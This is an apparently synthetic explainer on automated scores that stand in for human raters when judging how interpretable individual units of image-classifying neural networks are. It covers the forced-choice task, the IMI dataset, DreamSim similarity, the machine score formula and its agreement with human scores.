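# Automated scores that replace human raters in studies of unit interpretability

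## Units, explanation images and the human forced-choice task

An automated interpretability score estimates, without human raters, how easily a person could tell what one small component of an artificial neural network responds to. Such scores imitate a psychology experiment in which people look at images that activate the component strongly or weakly, then pick which of two new images will activate it more. The more often they are right, the more interpretable the component. Running this experiment with people is slow and expensive, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced them with a model of image similarity and called the result the Machine Interpretability Score. The score is at best as good a measure of interpretability as the human experiment, so the details of that experiment matter.

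### Units

Networks that classify images consist of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's output, and the last layer produces one number for each class, such as "beagle" or "teapot". A *unit* is any component whose response to an image is reduced to a single number, called its activation.

In a plain layer, the unit is a neuron, which gives one number per image. In a convolutional network, each layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a grid of numbers, one for every position. Researchers call this grid a channel or feature map and average over it to get one activation per image, which discards where in the image the response occurred. A unit may also be a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed weighted mixture of many neurons or channels. The rating procedure is the same for all of these, since it only needs one number per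 image.

Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain the internal computations of networks, often starts from single units in the hope that a network will become understandable piece by piece, much as early neuroscientists recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of mammals. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found direct evidence that individual units can matter by removing units from a network that classifies scenes. Removing four particular units from a layer of 512 cut its accuracy at recognising ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Removing the 20 most important units for this class cut it to 53.5%, but accuracy over all scene classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. Knowing what those few units respond to should therefore help explain how the network recognises ski resorts.

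In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) describe a unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars in GoogLeNet, an image classifier that much of this literature studies. Researchers call such units polysemantic, and Olah and his colleagues took them as a sign that neurons may not be the right way to divide up a network. Rating a network unit by unit therefore assumes that single units carry meaningful features at least some of the time. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) defend this assumption by pointing out that people predict the behaviour of single units better than chance, though they concede that this does not rule out other ways of encoding features.

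### Explanation images

Studies of this kind use images rather than words to show what a unit responds to. These *explanation images*, which many papers call reference images, come in two sets. Positive images activate the unit strongly, and negative images activate it weakly or push its activation as far below zero as possible. Researchers get these images in two ways.

The first way to get explanation images is to search a dataset. Researchers feed a large collection of photographs, usually ImageNet, through the network, record the unit's activation for each, sort the photographs by activation and take some from each end of the list. One pass through the collection is enough for every unit in the network. The drawback is that things in photographs seldom appear alone. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel give the example of a unit that responds to feathers. Its top images would mostly show birds,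 and a viewer could not easily tell whether the unit responds to the feathers, the beaks, the claws or the blue sky behind them.

Synthetic images are meant to solve this problem. Starting from random noise, an algorithm changes the pixels step by step to raise the unit's activation, so in principle the finished image contains only what drives the unit. In practice, the unconstrained procedure produces high-frequency noise that activates the unit strongly but that viewers cannot interpret. Researchers therefore add constraints, such as a penalty on noise or small random shifts and rotations of the image between steps. Because a single image can mislead, they may also add a term that rewards differences within a set of images. Olah and his co-authors describe a GoogLeNet unit whose first synthetic image suggested the tops of dogs' heads. A more varied set suggested fur texture instead, and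 the dataset images were broadly consistent with this, although they included a spoon close to dog fur in colour and texture. Synthetic images also take computing time. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel needed between two and 90 minutes on a graphics card to make one batch for one unit, and several batches per unit to set the strength of the diversity term.

### One trial of the task

Before 2020 nobody had measured whether explanation images help people predict the activations of units inside a network. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced a *forced-choice task* to measure this, and almost all later studies in this line of work reuse it.

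Each trial is shown on one screen, with nine negative explanation images on the left and nine positive ones on the right, all for the same unit. Two *query images*, photographs that are not among the eighteen, appear one above the other in the middle. One activates the unit strongly and the other weakly. The participant must choose the strongly activating image by clicking a number from 1 to 3 beside it, which also records how confident they are. They cannot pass. The screen then marks the correct image, and the next trial begins with another unit.

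Suppose a unit responds to fur texture. The positive images might show dogs and other shaggy things, the negative images smooth surfaces and open sky, and the queries a terrier and a sailing boat. Most people would choose the terrier, either because it resembles the positive images or because the boat belongs with the negative ones. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) treats the second strategy, elimination, as a flaw in the task.

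Participants do not need to know anything about neural networks. Borowski and her colleagues told lay participants that the positive images were the "favorite images" of a "computer program", and asked which of the two query images would be another favourite. Experts and lay people did about equally well.

With two options, guessing gives 50% correct. To check that accuracy depended on the explanation images, the experimenters left them out. Participants who saw only the two query images scored close to chance.

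The difficulty of the task depends on how the experimenters choose the images. Borowski and her colleagues wanted to measure how helpful the images could be at best, so they took both explanation and query images from the extremes of the activation range. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel follow a very similar procedure. To build 20 trials for a unit, they rank all photographs by activation. The top 180 supply the positive explanation images, and the next 20 supply the positive query images, one per trial. To keep the trials comparable, they divide the 180 into nine bands of 20 by rank and give each trial one image from every band. They choose the negative images the same way from the bottom of the ranking. Since the ImageNet training set holds about 1.28 million photographs, the positive images come from roughly the top 0.02%. These trials test whether a person can tell one extreme from the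 other, and leave out the middle of the range, where nearly all images lie.

The trial has the same form whether the explanation images are dataset photographs or synthetic images. Dataset images became the default because people did better with them. In the first experiment by Borowski and her colleagues, participants chose correctly in 92% of trials with dataset images and 82% with synthetic ones. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict the effect of covering part of an image in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, and synthetic images again gave no substantial advantage.

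### The human score

A unit's *human score* is the fraction of people's answers about it that are correct. Guessing would give about 0.5. The score does not include confidence ratings or reaction times. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel call it the interpretability score, and the 2024 paper on the machine version calls it the Human Interpretability Score (HIS). A model's score is the average over a sample of its units.

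The human score depends on both the unit and the explanation images. The same unit may get a different score if people see synthetic images instead of photographs. A score may be low because the unit responds to unrelated things, because it responds to something coherent that people do not notice, or because the particular images were a poor guide to what it responds to.

### The IMI dataset

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel produced the largest collection of such scores before automation. They released it in July 2023, according to the study's project page, as ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability (IMI). It covers 767 units in nine image models, which range in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some of the models differ in architecture, including two vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process these as a sequence. Others share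 an architecture but differ in training. Two of the nine were trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, and one was trained to withstand images altered to fool it.

The researchers selected each unit by drawing a random layer and then a random unit within it. Convolutional networks tend to have far more units in their later layers, so drawing from all units at once would have favoured those layers. The researchers left out the very first convolution layers, whose filters one can inspect directly.

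They planned to test 84 units per model, a compromise between statistical power and an even division of trials among workers. They wanted to be able to detect a difference of ten percentage points between two models' average scores, since they thought smaller differences were of no practical interest, and they calculated that this required 86 units. They wanted 30 answers per unit, with three people answering each of ten different trials, and estimated that the error in each unit's score would still have a standard deviation of 0.1. They also judged that a worker could do 40 real trials before losing concentration. With 84 units, the 2,520 trials per model divide evenly among 63 workers.

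The dataset's creators give a total of 767 units, but 84 units for each of nine models would make 756. Colin and colleagues report 80 units per model and 720 in all. The dataset's creators also ran harder versions of the task on two of the models, with less extreme query images, and by an oversight did not use exactly the same units in each version, which may explain the higher total.

Borowski and her colleagues had tested 33 people in a darkened room with their chins on a rest. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel recruited theirs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. To guard against careless work, they admitted only workers with at least 2,000 approved jobs and an approval rate of 99% or more. Each worker did at least five practice trials, then 40 real trials mixed with five that had an obvious answer. The researchers discarded the answers of anyone who missed more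 than one of these five, finished in under 135 seconds, took longer than 2,500 seconds, or chose the same position on the screen more than 90% of the time. They recruited replacements until 63 people had passed for every model and condition.

They collected 133,310 answers, which they describe as coming from more than 1,900 people. The main dataset consists of the 76,000 answers that passed every check. The rest are also released, for development and debugging; 10,570 of them failed only because the worker had taken part more than once. Each record holds the choice, the confidence rating and the reaction time, and the trial images are included. Workers earned 2.79 US dollars per session, at a target rate of 15 dollars an hour, whether or not their answers passed. The total cost, including the marketplace's fees, was about 12,000 dollars.

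### The cost of rating a whole network

Twelve thousand dollars paid for ratings of only a small fraction of the units. GoogLeNet, a small network by today's standards, has roughly 7,000 units, so the 84 drawn from it are little more than 1%. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimate that rating all of GoogLeNet's units with one kind of explanation image would take more than 200,000 answers and cost around 25,000 dollars.

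A sample of 84 units is large enough to compare the averages of two models. It is much less useful for finding the units in a network that people fail to understand, because it will miss nearly all of them. Changing a network to make its units easier to understand is harder still, since every altered version would need new human answers.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel applied their machine score to more than 70 million units in 835 models, and estimated that doing the same with human raters would cost over a billion dollars. They seem to have divided the whole 12,000 dollars by 767 units, which gives nearly 16 dollars a unit, but that money also paid for trials with synthetic images and for the harder versions. At the rate implied by the GoogLeNet estimate, under four dollars a unit, the cost would be nearer 250 million dollars, which is still prohibitive.

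IMI was released partly for this reason, in the hope that others would use the answers to build an automated rater that agrees with people, and that researchers could eventually train models against such a rater. The IMI paper also tested whether two simple statistics predict the human score, on the guess that a unit is easier to understand if its response is concentrated in one spot of the image or if it responds only rarely. Rank correlations between the first statistic and the human score ranged from −0.24 to 0.14 across the convolutional models, and the second had no meaningful relation to the score either. Both statistics describe the pattern of a unit's activations and ignore what the images look like, which was the only information people in the experiment had.

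## How a similarity model takes the place of the human rater

People doing the forced-choice task mostly compare a query image with two sets of explanation images and decide which set it resembles more. A *similarity model*, a program that scores how alike two images look, can attempt the same comparison. Computer vision researchers had already built several of these models for purposes such as measuring image quality. The machine score uses one of them, DreamSim, and a few lines of arithmetic.

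### LPIPS and DISTS

The simplest measures of likeness subtract one image from the other, pixel by pixel. They go wrong when, for example, a photograph is shifted sideways by a few pixels, because nearly every pixel value changes even though the picture looks the same to a viewer. In 2018 Zhang, Isola and colleagues found that activations inside neural networks track human judgements of likeness better than these older formulas do, even in networks not trained for that purpose. Their similarity model, LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), builds on this finding.

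LPIPS compares two images by passing both through a convolutional network that classifies photographs, usually AlexNet or VGG, and recording the feature maps of several layers. It measures the distance between the two images' maps at each layer, scales the distances by learned weights and combines them into one number. A larger number means the images look less alike. The weights come from human judgments of 64-by-64-pixel image patches that researchers had distorted by blurring, adding noise and similar means.

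DISTS, by Ding, Ma and colleagues, also compares feature maps, here from the network VGG16, but adds texture descriptors that cover the whole image. Two photographs of a lawn can therefore count as similar even if their blades of grass don't line up.

In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) argue that both models stay too close to the level of pixels and patches. People see at once when two photographs share a subject, pose or layout, even if they share little local detail. This limitation matters a lot for rating units, because a unit's explanation images are different photographs, often of different things, and may share only a single feature.

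### How human judgements shaped DreamSim

Fu and colleagues began by collecting human judgements of this broader kind of likeness. They generated 100,000 triplets of images with Stable Diffusion, which makes images from text. Each triplet came from a single prompt, "An image of a" followed by a category such as an animal, a flower, a dish or a place, so its images showed the same sort of thing but differed in pose, viewpoint, colour, shape or the number of objects. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then chose which of two images in a triplet looked more like the third, the reference.

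The researchers kept only the triplets on which people agreed. They dropped every triplet that drew a dissenting vote over ten rounds of voting, and at the end they required at least six unanimous votes. They also included check questions in which one of the options was the reference itself, and discarded all answers from the participants who failed at least one, about a fifth of the total. This left 20,019 triplets with an average of seven votes each.

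In a separate experiment, the researchers showed people pairs of images, each image for half a second, and asked whether the two were identical. The similarity models that agreed best with people on the triplets also tended to agree best with these quick judgements. This suggests that the triplet choices reflect a fairly automatic part of perception, as the researchers had hoped, and not just one way of reading the question.

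DreamSim combines three existing vision models: DINO, which learned from images without labels, and CLIP and OpenCLIP, which learned to match images with captions. Each model turns an image into a vector, a long list of numbers, and DreamSim joins the three vectors end to end. The similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their joined vectors. It equals 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Fu and colleagues mostly use the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity.

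Even without further training, models of this kind agreed with people on the triplets more often than LPIPS and DISTS did, though DINO still disagreed about 10% of the time. Fu and colleagues then tuned them on the human choices. For each triplet they computed

loss = max(0, 0.05 − (distance to the rejected image − distance to the chosen image)),

where both distances run from the reference, and adjusted the models to make the loss smaller. Suppose the chosen image lies at a distance of 0.30 and the rejected one at 0.32. The gap is 0.02 and the loss is 0.03, so training pushes the two further apart. Once the gap reaches 0.05, the loss is zero and the triplet has no further effect.

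Twenty thousand triplets is a small training set for networks of this size, so the researchers left the original weights unchanged and trained small added matrices, a method known as LoRA. This tuned only about 0.67% of each model's parameters and worked better than retraining the full networks. The final model agreed with people on 96.16% of triplets.

That figure would be lower for arbitrary images, because the researchers had removed every triplet on which people disagreed. The tuning taught DreamSim which of two images people find more similar to a reference, but not how sure they are. All the votes it learned from were unanimous, and training rewarded a gap of 0.5 between the two images' similarity scores no more than a gap of 0.05. The machine score depends on the size of such gaps, so it needs a constant fitted to human answers from another source.

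Fu and colleagues also altered parts of the images to see what affects DreamSim's output. Foreground objects affected it more than the background did. Removing colour, shading or structure reduced its agreement with people more than mirroring the reference image did. DreamSim should therefore find it easier to handle a unit that responds to birds than one that responds to the sky behind them.

### The simulated task of 2023

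Before DreamSim was used for this purpose, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) simulated the forced-choice task with LPIPS in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*. For each of the two query images, they computed the similarity to the nine positive explanation images, ignoring the negative ones, and kept only the highest value. The query with the higher value counted as the simulated answer, and a unit's accuracy was the share of its trials in which this answer was correct.

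For the unit that responds to fur texture, the queries might be a terrier and a sailing boat. If one of the nine positive images shows another terrier, the terrier query gets a high value from that image alone, regardless of the other eight. The boat has no close match among the nine, so the simulated answer is correct.

Klindt and colleagues found that this accuracy was perfect or nearly perfect for many units. Because the query images come from the two extremes of the activation range, even a crude measure of likeness can often separate them. The rule also discards information, since a trial the terrier wins narrowly counts as much as one it wins easily, so units that differ a good deal can end up with the same score. For this reason, and because the simulated task took more computation, the researchers used it only to validate a simpler index based on how similar a unit's top images are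 to one another.

Choosing less extreme query images brought accuracy down from the ceiling. In a network that classifies small photographs into ten classes, accuracy fell as the queries moved away from the extremes, whether similarity was measured by average colour, LPIPS or whether two images share a class label. One could rate units on these harder trials, or keep the extreme queries and record the margin by which the correct one wins.

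### The machine score step by step

Zimmermann and colleagues took the second course. David Klindt, an author of both papers, had proposed building the measure on image similarity. Unlike the 2023 simulation, the score uses DreamSim, includes the negative explanation images, averages over all the images in a set instead of keeping only the closest, and gives each trial a probability instead of a right or wrong answer.

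Each trial has the same form as in the experiments with people. The calculation starts with the similarity of one query to one set of explanation images. DreamSim compares the query with each of the nine images in the set, and the average of the nine numbers is the similarity to the set:

s(q, E) = [f(q, e₁) + f(q, e₂) + … + f(q, e₉)] / 9

Here q is a query image, E is a set of explanation images e₁ to e₉, and f is the DreamSim similarity of two images. Each trial requires the average of f(q, eᵢ) over E four times, once for each pairing of the two queries with the two sets.

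The next step asks, for each query, whether it looks more like the positive set E⁺ or the negative set E⁻:

Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

A positive value means that the query resembles the positive images more. An ideal pair would have a positive value for the strongly activating query q⁺ and a negative value for the weakly activating query q⁻. This is more than the task requires, however. A rater only has to pick one of the two, so it is enough that the value for q⁺ is the larger, and the calculation uses the difference:

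margin = Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)

A sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, turns the margin into the probability of a correct choice:

p = σ(margin / 0.16), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If the margin is zero, p is 0.5, the same as guessing. If the wrong query fits the positive images better, the margin is negative and p falls below 0.5. The unit's machine score is the mean of p over 20 trials.

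Here is the whole calculation for one trial of the fur unit, with invented similarities:

| Query image | Similarity to positive images | Similarity to negative images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier (activates the unit strongly) | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Sailing boat (activates it weakly) | 0.32 | 0.40 | −0.08 |

The margin is 0.25 − (−0.08) = 0.33. Dividing by 0.16 gives about 2.06, and the sigmoid of 2.06 is about 0.89. If the other 19 trials came out the same, the unit's machine score would be 0.89.

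Without the negative images, the margin would be 0.55 − 0.32 = 0.23 and the probability about 0.81. The boat's likeness to the negative images raises the margin just as the terrier's likeness to the positive ones does, so the simulated rater can succeed by elimination, as people can. A unit may get a high score even if its positive images have little in common, provided its negative images look alike and the wrong query looks like them.

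Averaging has a consequence that is easy to see from the mathematics. If one scales all DreamSim vectors to length 1, the cosine of the angle between two vectors is simply their dot product, and the average of nine dot products with the same query equals the dot product of the query with the average of the nine vectors. The margin then becomes

margin = (q⁺ − q⁻) · (ē⁺ − ē⁻),

where q⁺ and q⁻ now stand for the vectors of the two queries and ē⁺ and ē⁻ for the average vectors of the two explanation sets. The eighteen explanation images enter the calculation only through the difference between two averages.

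The average is a fair summary for a unit that responds to one kind of thing, but it may not be for a polysemantic unit. Suppose that six of the nine positive images show cats and three show cars, and that the correct query shows a car and has a similarity of 0.6 to each car and 0.1 to each cat. The average is about 0.27, whereas the 2023 rule of keeping the closest match would give 0.6. Averaging therefore tends to lower the scores of units with mixed explanation images. That may be desirable in a measure of interpretability, but it imitates a human rater less faithfully, because a person can notice the three cars and ignore the cats.

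### Whether the constant multiplies or divides

In the published formula, the constant multiplies the margin. *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024), an earlier workshop version of the paper, gives the same formula with the same constant, 0.16. As written, the formula cannot produce the scores the researchers report.

A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so each query's difference Δ lies between −2 and 2 and the margin cannot exceed 4. Multiplying 4 by 0.16 gives 0.64, and the sigmoid of 0.64 is about 0.655, so no unit could score above 0.66, however clear its explanation images. The trial with the terrier and the boat would get 0.51, hardly better than guessing. Yet Zimmermann and colleagues report an average machine score of 0.99 for the 42 highest-scoring units they picked from each of two networks.

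Dividing by 0.16 resolves this. A margin of 0.1 then gives a probability of 0.65, a margin of 0.5 gives 0.96, and a probability of 0.99 requires a margin of about 0.74, which is large but possible. Many machine learning formulas divide by a constant called a temperature, so the researchers most likely computed the score with a temperature of 0.16 and wrote it down as a factor. If so, the constant in the published formula should be 1/0.16, or 6.25. Anyone who reimplements the score from the paper should divide by 0.16.

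### What the constant does

The constant sets how quickly the probability rises with the margin. Zimmermann and colleagues chose it by drawing 5% of the units in IMI at random, about 38 units, and adjusting the constant until the machine scores covered roughly the same range as the human scores. They point out that this is the only free parameter in the metric, so there is little danger of overfitting the IMI answers. DreamSim has many parameters of its own, but those were set using the triplets and in the earlier training of its three component models, without the human answers about units. The researchers suggest that more human answers could be used to tune DreamSim directly for this purpose.

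Because the constant is always positive, a trial has a probability above 0.5 exactly when its margin is positive, so the constant cannot turn a wrong choice into a right one. It does change how much a clear win counts compared with a narrow one. For example, the right query might win all 20 trials for each of two units, with a margin of 0.15 each time for the first and 0.6 for the second. Both units would score 100% under the right-or-wrong rule of 2023, but with the constant at 0.16 they score 0.72 and 0.98. By separating such units, the machine score avoids the ceiling that Klindt and colleagues ran into.

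A much smaller constant would bring the ceiling back. As the constant approaches zero, the probability approaches 1 for every positive margin and 0 for every negative margin, so the score becomes plain accuracy. With a very large constant, the sigmoid is almost a straight line over the range of possible margins, so all scores fall close to 0.5 and their order depends only on each unit's average margin.

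Accuracy and average margin, the two extremes, can rank the same units differently. For example, one unit might have a margin of 0.33 in every trial, while another has a margin of 0.8 in half of its trials and −0.1 in the rest. The uneven unit has the higher average margin, 0.35, but the simulated rater gets half of its trials wrong. With the constant at 0.16, the steady unit scores 0.89 and the uneven one 0.67. The score is therefore closer to accuracy than to average margin in this case, which seems right for an imitation of people who give right or wrong answers. So the constant somewhat affects the ranking of units as well as the scale of the scores. But the researchers had only one number to fit, so they could not have steered the ranking of particular units by much.

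Zimmermann and colleagues also applied the score to synthetic explanation images without refitting the constant, although they note that other kinds of explanation image may need other settings. Like the human score, the machine score applies to a unit paired with a particular kind of explanation image. The workshop version suggests using the highest score across several kinds as a general score for the unit, but the later paper leaves open how to combine the scores.

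### How the trials are made

The trials follow the procedure that Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used with people. For N trials, the procedure uses 10 × N photographs from each end of the activation ranking. At each end, the most extreme 9 × N serve as explanations and the remaining N as queries. The researchers chose 20 trials because earlier experiments with people had used up to 20 per unit.

This procedure is not meaningful for units whose activation is practically the same for every photograph, because there are no extremes to choose from. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore leave out units whose highest and lowest activations over the whole training set differ by less than 10⁻⁸. Of the 835 models they rated, 256 have no such units. Such units make up more than 1% of all units in 89 models and more than 5% in 22.

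The number of trials affects both the precision of the average and which photographs are used, so adding a single trial changes the photographs in all the others. With five trials, the positive queries are the photographs ranked 46th to 50th by activation, and with 20 trials they are those ranked 181st to 200th.

To see how much the number of trials matters, the researchers rescored the units of GoogLeNet with 1 to 19 trials and compared the results with the score from 20. In one version, they made 20 trials and averaged only some of them. The gap to the full score shrank towards zero as they included more trials, which was almost inevitable because the average of 19 trials can differ from the average of all 20 by at most 0.05. In the other version, they made new trials for each number, as someone using fewer trials would have to do, and the gap shrank more slowly. The differences they plot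 are on the order of hundredths, which suggests that somewhat fewer trials would have served nearly as well.

Both comparisons use the 20-trial score as the standard, so they cannot show how much that score would change with 100 or 200 trials. If the probabilities for one unit vary from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 20 of them has a standard error of about 0.045. The human scores in IMI were expected to have an error of about 0.1. On these figures the machine score would be steadier, largely because a probability varies less from trial to trial than an answer that is either right or wrong. The machine score could still be inaccurate. DreamSim returns the same numbers for the same images every time, so if it misses what a group of images has in common, more trials of the same kind will not correct the mistake.

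### Why it is cheap

Rating a unit means finding its explanation images and query images, computing the similarities, and calculating a score from them. When the explanation images are photographs, a single pass of the training set through the network is enough to find both sets of images for every unit, as in the experiments with people.

Scoring 70 million units takes about 50 billion image comparisons. Each trial compares two queries with eighteen explanation images, which makes 36 comparisons, or 720 per unit over 20 trials. If DreamSim had to process the images again for every unit, the 400 photographs per unit would also require 28 billion passes through three large vision models.

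Zimmermann and colleagues avoid nearly all of this work because DreamSim turns each image into a vector independently, then compares two images by computing the cosine between their vectors. The researchers can therefore run each photograph through DreamSim once and store its vector. This takes 1.28 million passes, one for each photograph in the training set, instead of the 28 billion, and the same vectors serve for every unit of every model. Each comparison then requires only looking up two vectors and computing one cosine.

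The remaining work is mainly to pass the training set through the network whose units are being rated. This took less than an hour per model on average on a single older graphics card, such as an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti or a V100, though larger models took longer. The researchers estimate that reproducing all their experiments would take about 1,000 hours of computing. At two dollars an hour, that would cost 2,000 dollars, a sixth of the cost of the human answers for the 767 units in IMI.

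Using synthetic explanation images would remove most of this saving, because each unit's images take time to make and, being new, have no stored DreamSim vectors. Zimmermann and colleagues used photographs throughout when they rated their 70 million units.

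## How closely machine scores match human scores

A machine score is useful only if it agrees with the human score it replaces. IMI contains human scores for 767 units, so the two can be compared directly. Zimmermann and colleagues report that machine and human scores agree both when averaged over whole models and for single units, and that machine scores also agree with human answers collected afterwards. The correlations are all high, from 0.80 to 0.98, but the highest is the least informative.

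Studies compare machine scores with human scores using two standard measures. Pearson's correlation measures how closely pairs of values follow a straight line, with 1 for a perfect rising line and 0 for no linear relation. Spearman's correlation does the same for ranks, so it depends only on how the scores order the units. A constant offset changes neither correlation, so both would stay the same if every machine score were 0.1 too high.

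### Averages of whole models

The comparison of models covers 14 conditions. Nine are the IMI models in the standard task, and the other five are harder versions of the task, with less extreme query images, that Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel ran on two of the models. For each condition, they averaged the human scores and the machine scores over the units. The two sets of averages had a Pearson correlation of 0.98 and a Spearman correlation of 0.94. Zimmermann and colleagues regard this as strong evidence for the machine score, because they had not used the ranking of the models to build it.

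However, LPIPS and DISTS, the two older similarity models, do just as well on this test. The researchers recomputed the machine score with each of them in place of DreamSim and got these correlations with the human scores:

| Similarity model | Model averages, Pearson | Model averages, Spearman | Single units, Pearson | Single units, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
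| DISTS | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| DreamSim | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

(Another plot in the same appendix swaps the two unit-level values for LPIPS, which makes no practical difference.)

On model averages, DreamSim has the lowest Spearman correlation of the three scores, but with only 14 data points, a gap of 0.01 or 0.02 is too small to be meaningful. On single units, LPIPS is far worse than DreamSim. Model averages are therefore a weak test of how closely a score matches human judgments, because they don't show this difference.

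It is weak partly because averaging hides mistakes. LPIPS misjudges many units, but if its errors are random, they largely cancel in an average over 84 units, shrinking about ninefold. Averaging also reduces the noise in the human answers, so the mean of a model's 2,520 answers has a standard error of less than one percentage point.

The harder versions of the task also raise the correlation between machine and human scores. In the standard task, people scored around 80% on all nine models, so those nine points lie close together. The averages in the plot run from roughly 0.6 to 0.9, so most of that spread must come from the harder versions, where people did much worse. To get a high correlation, a similarity model mainly needs to do worse on the harder versions too, which is easy. In the 2023 simulation by Klindt and colleagues, even a comparison of average colours did worse as the query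 images became less extreme.

Zimmermann and colleagues do not give a correlation for the nine standard conditions alone, but one can calculate a minimum for it. Spearman's correlation depends on the sum of the squared differences between ranks, and with 14 points, a value of 0.94 corresponds to a sum of about 27. If the five harder versions take the bottom five places in both rankings, as seems likely, the nine standard conditions contribute at most that whole sum, and their own rank correlation is at least about 0.75. The machine score therefore recovers much of the order of the nine models, although the same arithmetic gives slightly higher minimums for LPIPS and DISTS.

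It is also unclear how much of that order reflects real differences between the nine models. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested the differences and found that most were not statistically significant for photographs. Their clearest finding was that none of the newer models did better than GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine, and that the ConvNeXt and the vision transformers did worse. GoogLeNet also ranks first on the machine score.

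For synthetic explanation images, Zimmermann and colleagues kept the constant they had fitted for photographs and again compared averages. Pearson's correlation was 0.95 and Spearman's was 0.88. The comparison covers fewer models, because IMI has no synthetic images for the two vision transformers, and the scores span a narrower range, from about 0.55 to 0.75. It is reassuring that the score carries over without adjustment, but this comparison has the same weakness as the photograph comparison, and the researchers give no unit-by-unit correlation.

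### Single units

Most uses of the machine score depend on its accuracy for single units. For example, knowing that a network's average score is accurate does little to help someone find the units that people fail to understand.

Over all units in IMI, the machine score has a correlation of 0.80 with the human score, by both measures. A straight-line prediction from the machine score, which uses DreamSim, therefore accounts for about 64% of the variance in the human scores, compared with about 25% for LPIPS and 49% for DISTS. With 767 units, a correlation of 0.80 has a standard error of only about 0.013, so DreamSim's lead is far too large to be due to chance. The three similarity models rank in the same order here as they do in matching human judgements of whole images.

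In 2023, Klindt and colleagues tested whether their LPIPS-based rule, which simulates human answers, chose the same image from each pair of query images as the people in IMI did. They report agreement as an AUC, which measures how well one quantity separates two classes of cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Of the four ResNet-50 layers they looked at, the AUC reached 0.71 in the two earlier ones, and agreement was weaker in the two later ones.

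They called the result a good first proxy, with room for improvement, and limited their further analyses of image models to an early layer. The AUC can't be compared with the correlations above because it is based on single choices, which are much noisier than a unit's average over 30 answers. But the pattern across layers fits LPIPS's focus on local detail, since units in early layers tend to respond to colours, edges and textures, and those in later layers respond more often to kinds of objects.

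### Noise in the human scores

A correlation of 0.80 leaves 36% of the variance unexplained, but part of that comes from noise in the human scores. Each score in IMI is based on about 30 answers, and a different 30 people would have given a somewhat different score.

The size of this error follows from the statistics of coin flips. If people in general get a fraction p of a unit's trials right, and n of them answer independently, the standard error of the measured score is

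√(p(1 − p)/n).

For a unit with a true score of 0.8 and 30 answers, the standard error of the measured score is √(0.8 × 0.2/30), or about 0.07, so the measured score will usually fall between 0.65 and 0.95. Two units that people understand equally well may easily get scores of 0.73 and 0.87, and no method could predict which gets the higher one. The error is larger for units near chance (0.09 at a true score of 0.5) and smaller for very clear ones (0.04 at 0.95).

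This noise limits how high any correlation with the human scores can go. Even a predictor that knew every unit's true score would not match the measured scores exactly. The highest correlation it could reach, the *noise ceiling*, is

ceiling = (spread of the true scores) / (spread of the measured scores),

where "spread" means the standard deviation across units. Noise makes the measured scores more spread out than the true ones, so the ratio is below 1. To find the true spread, one subtracts the noise from the measured spread, using squares:

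(true spread)² = (measured spread)² − (typical noise)².

Zimmermann and colleagues do not state the measured spread. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found 0.15 in a pilot study with members of their own laboratory, which is a reasonable guess for IMI too. With that spread and an average score of 0.8, the typical noise is 0.069 and the true spread is 0.133, so the ceiling is 0.133/0.15, or about 0.89.

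Zimmermann and colleagues put the ceiling at 0.82, which makes a correlation of 0.80 nearly perfect, as they say, but a ceiling of 0.89 would leave some room for improvement.

### Testing the published ceiling

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated their ceiling by simulation. They treated each unit's measured human score as the probability of a correct answer and drew new random answers with that probability to get a simulated human score. They say they then correlated the machine scores with these simulated scores and repeated the procedure 1,000 times.

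The simulation as described cannot produce a ceiling. It adds more noise to the measured scores, which can only weaken their correlation with the machine score. The simulated correlation must on average fall below the 0.80 found with the measured scores, so it cannot be 0.82.

A more natural version would correlate the simulated scores with the measured scores they came from, treating the measured scores as a perfect predictor. The resulting ceiling is too high because the measured scores already contain noise, which has raised some units' scores and lowered others'. The simulation counts these accidental differences as real and then adds new noise, so the real differences between units look larger relative to the noise than they are.

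The next table shows how much this matters if the average human score is 0.8, each unit has 30 independent answers, and the correlation between machine scores and measured scores is 0.80.

| Spread of measured scores | True ceiling | Ceiling if measured scores serve as the perfect predictor | Result of the simulation as described |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
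| 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| 0.18 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.75 |

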